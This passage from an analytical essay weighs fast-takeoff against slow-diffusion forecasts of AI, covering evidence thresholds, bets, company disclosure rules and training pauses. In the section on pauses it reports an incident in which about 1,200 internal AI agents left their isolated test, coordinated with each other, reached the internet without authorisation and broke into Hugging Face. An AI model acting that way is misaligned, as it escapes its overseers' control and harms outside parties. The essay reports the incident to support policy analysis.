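Newman is right that the average hides a serious error, because the starting point was part of the forecast. But a score of 17% exaggerates the delay. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, uplift would rise from 1.6x to 2.1x in a little over four months.

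The most dramatic changes in *AI 2027* begin in 2027, so the good score for revenue doesn't confirm the explosion it describes. Newman argues that the fast and slow views make similar predictions for the period before strong AGI, though Lifland expects useful evidence before then.

### Can anyone grade the slow-diffusion forecasts?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made few forecasts that critics can check. They said that 2027 would look much like 2025, but didn't say which measures should stay similar. If AI companies' revenue grows tenfold and unemployment doesn't change, either side could claim to have been right. Their forecast that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years is clearer. It could be proved wrong early, but nobody can confirm it before the 2070s.

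Acemoglu's much more precise forecast is that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. In August 2025, Americans said AI was saving them 1.6% of their working hours. If even half of that time became extra output, AI had already produced the entire gain he forecast for the decade. His forecast therefore looks too low, but people's estimates of time saved are unreliable.

The surveys' adoption forecasts are a better test, because later surveys can measure actual adoption. For 2030, the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of American working hours. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the institute's panel expected 18%. Bick, Blandin and Deming put the actual share at 5.7% in August 2025. If it keeps rising by as many percentage points a month as it did over the previous nine months, it will pass 10% in autumn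 2027 and reach about 16% by mid-2030. The economists' forecast seems too low and the panel's about right, although the surveys may not define AI use in the same way.

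## Observations on which the two sides predict different things

A government that has to decide now whether to plan for a fast takeoff can't wait for the 2030 forecasts to be tested. Earlier observations can help only if the two camps predict different results. In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for such observations at a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found none, according to the joint essay in Asterisk.

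### Why agreement makes evidence weak

By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two views according to how probable each view made it:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability under the fast view / probability under the slow view)

If someone considers the two views equally likely, an event that the fast view gives a probability of 0.9 and the slow view gives 0.85 will barely change her mind. When it happens, her belief in the fast view rises from 50% to only 51%. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it would rise to 67%. These numbers are illustrative, but most news about AI capability resembles the first case, because both camps expected high scores. About twelve independent events of the first kind would move her as far as one of the second kind, and benchmark records are not independent, since one better model often sets several at once.

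Narayanan and Kapoor have warned their own supporters not to treat one weak model release as evidence for their argument, which doesn't depend on capabilities stalling. When interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they called the surge strange in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They added that a breakthrough the next day should not count against their argument either. That goes too far. If a laboratory built an AI that learned a new job as quickly as a person does, for example, it would undermine their claim that strong AGI needs a slow feedback loop with the real world.

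More data may not settle the dispute, even where the two sides' predictions differ. CSET concluded from the workshop that each view comes with its own assumptions about how AI research works, so people can interpret the same figures differently. Some observers see the heavy use of AI at AI companies as the start of the loop that Good described, while others compare it to the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. Both groups could accept that AI will soon write all the code but would disagree about whether it can also choose the experiments. Evidence on that question is therefore more useful than another estimate of the share of code AI writes.

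The forecasts overlap less now than in 2025. In the joint essay, both camps expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025. A year later, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor had said 2027 would look much like 2025. The workshop found no near-term disagreement, but that result is now out of date, and the next year or so could provide much stronger evidence than the last.

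### Measures that could separate the views

In the table below, "stated" marks a prediction that a member of the camp has published, and "inferred" marks one that follows from the camp's arguments. Except for Kokotajlo's revenue figures, the thresholds are suggestions that neither side has agreed to.

| Measure | Fast takeoff | Slow diffusion | Result that would count against a view | What could mislead |
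|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research uplift and its growth | Stated: coding uplift reaches about 20x in 2028 | Inferred: gains level off as other work becomes the bottleneck | Fast: coding uplift under 3x at the end of 2027. Slow: the whole research process runs 5x as fast | Staff overestimate their speed; keen users avoid trials |
| Algorithmic progress with fixed computing power | Stated: efficiency may double faster and faster once AI does the research | Stated: a shortage of real-world data, among other things, limits progress | Fast: AI does nearly all the research but the pace stays the same. Slow: the pace triples for a year without more chips | One-off gains; secret training figures |
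| Lag between tests and real projects | Inferred: constant or shrinking | Inferred: growing, because tests leave out the hardest parts | Fast: the lag doubles from about 18 months to three years. Slow: it falls below six months, even for messy projects | Staff give better agents harder tasks |
| AI companies' revenue | Stated: growth of 4x or more in 2026 suggests earlier dates | Inferred: rapid growth from a small base, then a long slowdown | Fast: growth of 2x or less. Slow: two more years of 4x growth | Wider use of unchanged models; chips moved from customers to research |
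| Time from a capability's release to wide use | Inferred: short for AI that can do a whole job | Stated: slow, because organisations and laws must change | Fast: reliable AI workers are on sale for five years and few firms use them. Slow: hospitals and banks hand over whole jobs within two years | Counting access as use |
| Growth in world output | Stated: radical change within about a decade | Stated: gradual growth, as with electricity or the internet | Fast: growth still near 3% five years after strong AGI. Slow: growth above 10% for two years | Recovery from a recession |
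| Forecasting elections and other world events | Inferred: AI eventually outperforms the best human teams | Stated: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people | Fast: no advantage even after AI surpasses experts at most other work. Slow: clear wins over trained teams on hundreds of questions | Luck; leaked answers |

The uplift threshold is easy for the fast view to meet. If coding uplift was 2x in August 2026 and the gain above 1x doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimated, uplift will be about 10x at the end of 2027. A reliable measurement of 3x would mean his trend had not held. But even 10x would not refute the slow view, because coding is only part of research.

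For AI research as a whole, METR (2025) suggested watching for a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress. Even the existing pace requires investment that may be unsustainable, so a tripling might mean that AI was transforming research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues report that in METR's pilot survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR later estimated a doubling at Anthropic, which is much of the way to that threshold, but the estimate covers only one company.

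METR also chose indicators of what might follow. Unprecedented rises in world energy consumption would indicate extremely rapid growth, while unprecedented falls, or disasters on the scale of COVID-19, would indicate instability. Energy is a good indicator of an industrial explosion, because new factories and robots need power. But it could easily fail to show the beginning of a software-driven takeoff, which would run on chips that companies already have.

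Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast world events much better than trained teams of people. They argue that enormous amounts of computation give AI a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting, where trained teams with simple tools can already get almost all the accuracy that the available data allow. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution put no particular pressure on people to become perfect forecasters, so there is little reason to think they have reached the limit. A tournament could test the prediction unusually soon, within a year or two. A win for AI would show that Narayanan and Kapoor had underestimated it at forecasting, but not that hospitals or ministries will adopt it any faster.

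AI research could also speed up while the economy doesn't. This would confirm much of what the AI Futures Project expects inside AI companies, but if it lasted for years, it would also be the best possible evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A short delay would be weak evidence for them, since the AI Futures Project also expects the rest of society to feel the effects last.

### What the forecasters say would change their minds

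In a post for the AI Futures Project at the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo listed the evidence he would look for. He would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it grew twofold or less. Growth for the year seems set to exceed fourfold. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, roughly five and a half times as much as a year earlier.

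This result is better evidence about dates than about takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor can also explain high revenue, because they had already noticed AI companies putting more effort into building products and helping customers use them. If revenue kept quadrupling annually for another two years, the two companies would take in about $1.7 trillion a year, which would be harder to reconcile with slow diffusion.

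Kokotajlo also said he would expect AGI sooner if benchmark trends, especially time horizons, continued at their current pace. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, partly because companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and could not keep expanding it at the same rate. The slowdown has not appeared yet. He also worried that METR would have stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them is so expensive. METR instead added longer tasks in November 2026.

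Kokotajlo most wanted a good study of coding uplift every six months, so that he could extrapolate the trend. He didn't get this, because METR's second trial probably understated the gain. He had said he might rethink the model once he had reliable data on the trend, but the AI Futures Project made uplift its main method in August 2026, before there was a reliable trend.

He was too pessimistic in expecting little evidence about takeoff speed within the year. METR's report on Anthropic and the *TasteVal* experiments on research judgement both made a fast takeoff look more likely, though both have weaknesses.

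Kokotajlo deserves credit for naming thresholds in advance, but nearly all of them concern when AGI will arrive. He doesn't name a result that would persuade him that AGI would change the world slowly. Even a year of poor revenue and flat benchmarks would have led him only to expect AGI later, not to expect its effects to be slower.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, but the term has several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues note that on the loosest definition, a technology only has to contribute to its own improvement, as almost every technology has. A stricter definition requires AI to have fully automated its own improvement. AI companies clearly meet the first definition but not the second. Unless they choose a definition, critics could say the condition has been met while Narayanan and Kapoor deny it.

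They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. They consider this level of capability necessary for transformation but not always sufficient. If agents reached it in insurance, for example, and insurers barely changed over the next five years, the obvious explanation would be obstacles outside the technology. If the industry reorganised within a year, those obstacles must have been weak.

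### Joint measures and bets

The joint essay promises measures that would show which future is approaching. Such measures could help more than more forecasts would, because the camps also disagree about the present, including how fast AI is spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor have also taken part in efforts to agree on indicators, including one by the Golden Gate Institute for AI.

To bet publicly, both sides would have to agree on a measure, a date and a judge. But bets are unattractive when forecasts are close. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and one side puts the chance at 90% and the other at 85%. At a price of 87.5 cents, each side expects to gain only 2.5 cents. If their probabilities were 60% and 30%, a price of 45 cents would give each an expected gain of 15 cents.

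Bets about the distant future are also hard to arrange because someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 may doubt that money will be useful to him afterwards. He would rather receive the money now and repay a larger sum if the world still looks ordinary in 2035, but then his opponent has to trust him to pay. Cunningham and colleagues want better incentives for people to take part in prediction markets, where many people can trade such bets. A market could provide a judge and hold the stakes, but it could not make a payout in 2035 worth more to someone who expects the world to be unrecognisable by then.

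### What companies would have to disclose

The most informative measurements are inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish three things above all: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending, and how much AI contributes to research, such as the share of technical advances it produces. They found no data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research.

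Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, weighting each research input by its share of spending. Suppose that over six months a company's algorithmic efficiency, staff and experiments all grow 1.7-fold, while the computing power its AI agents use grows 100-fold. If agents account for 1% of spending, the return to research is about 0.93. If they account for 20%, it is about 0.40. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 17% in the first case and about 38% in the second. The formula assumes steady growth, and a hundredfold jump violates that assumption, so these numbers only illustrate how much the undisclosed share of spending on agents could change the answer.

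Computing power also makes it uncertain whether a software explosion is possible. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, leave out the need for chips to run experiments. In a technical appendix, they consider a case in which AI labour can only partly make up for a shortage of chips, and computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort. All the estimates then fall by two thirds, to between about 0.4 and 0.6, and the feedback loop dies out.

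Ho and Whitfill propose to settle this with experiments, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they know far more than outsiders who rely on headcounts and press reports.

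Companies have obvious reasons to keep such figures from competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors. Some of the information, such as how much chips, data and long training runs hold research back, would help assess in advance whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Other figures, such as AI's share of research contributions and the pace of algorithmic improvement, would help detect one that had begun. Companies would also report how they supervise their internal AI systems and what goes wrong with them. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to measure.

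Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes a similar list that separates AI's ability to automate particular research tasks from how far each company has automated them. A growing gap between the two would show that diffusion can be slow even inside an AI company.

Reports can also be wrong or incomplete, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to work inside some companies. They compare these evaluators to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors. An evaluator could check, for example, whether a company had credited AI with a person's idea because an agent wrote the code for it.

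### Pauses and missed dates

In 2026, AI companies paused training and withheld models, which makes forecasts harder to grade. Chan and colleagues describe one reason for caution. About 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Longer and more widespread pauses are possible. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

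The AI Futures Project considers forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown more informative than trying to predict how much people will slow AI down. This is reasonable, but it means that a forecast can miss its date either because it was wrong about AI progress or because people deliberately slowed AI down.

Suppose someone considers the fast and slow views equally likely. Under the fast view, there is a 50% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Under the slow view, the chance is 2%, an invented figure. If the AI arrives by then, her confidence in the fast view rises to 96%. If it doesn't, and nobody has slowed development down, her confidence falls to 34%. If a long international halt prevents it, her confidence stays near 50%. If it doesn't arrive and she can't tell whether there has been a slowdown,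 but thinks there was an even chance of one that would have prevented it, her confidence falls to 43%.

A forecast that is two years too early is still wrong even if companies paused training for three months. The right adjustment for such a pause isn't always three months, since researchers may continue small experiments during it or need extra time afterwards to build safeguards. To keep its forecast testable, the AI Futures Project would have to state beforehand which slowdowns count and roughly how much time each one adds. Otherwise it could explain away almost any failure, because some company will probably have delayed something.

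Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably treat a pause as some support for their view. They emphasise that people and institutions can shape how AI affects society, and describe their thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction. But a pause would show only that people can delay AI, not that it would have spread slowly otherwise.

Withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company can keep using it internally. CSET warns that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. Until then, productivity statistics, adoption surveys and employment figures for every other industry would look normal.

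Revenue could even fall during a takeoff. Suppose a company uses half of its chips to serve customers and half for research. If it decides that faster research is worth more than sales and moves half of the chips serving customers to research, it can serve only half as much demand, but its research computing power rises by 50%. Disappointing revenue in 2027 could therefore mean that customers had lost interest, that the company had slowed down for safety, or that it had begun to automate its research in earnest. To tell these apart, outsiders would have to know how the company was using its chips.
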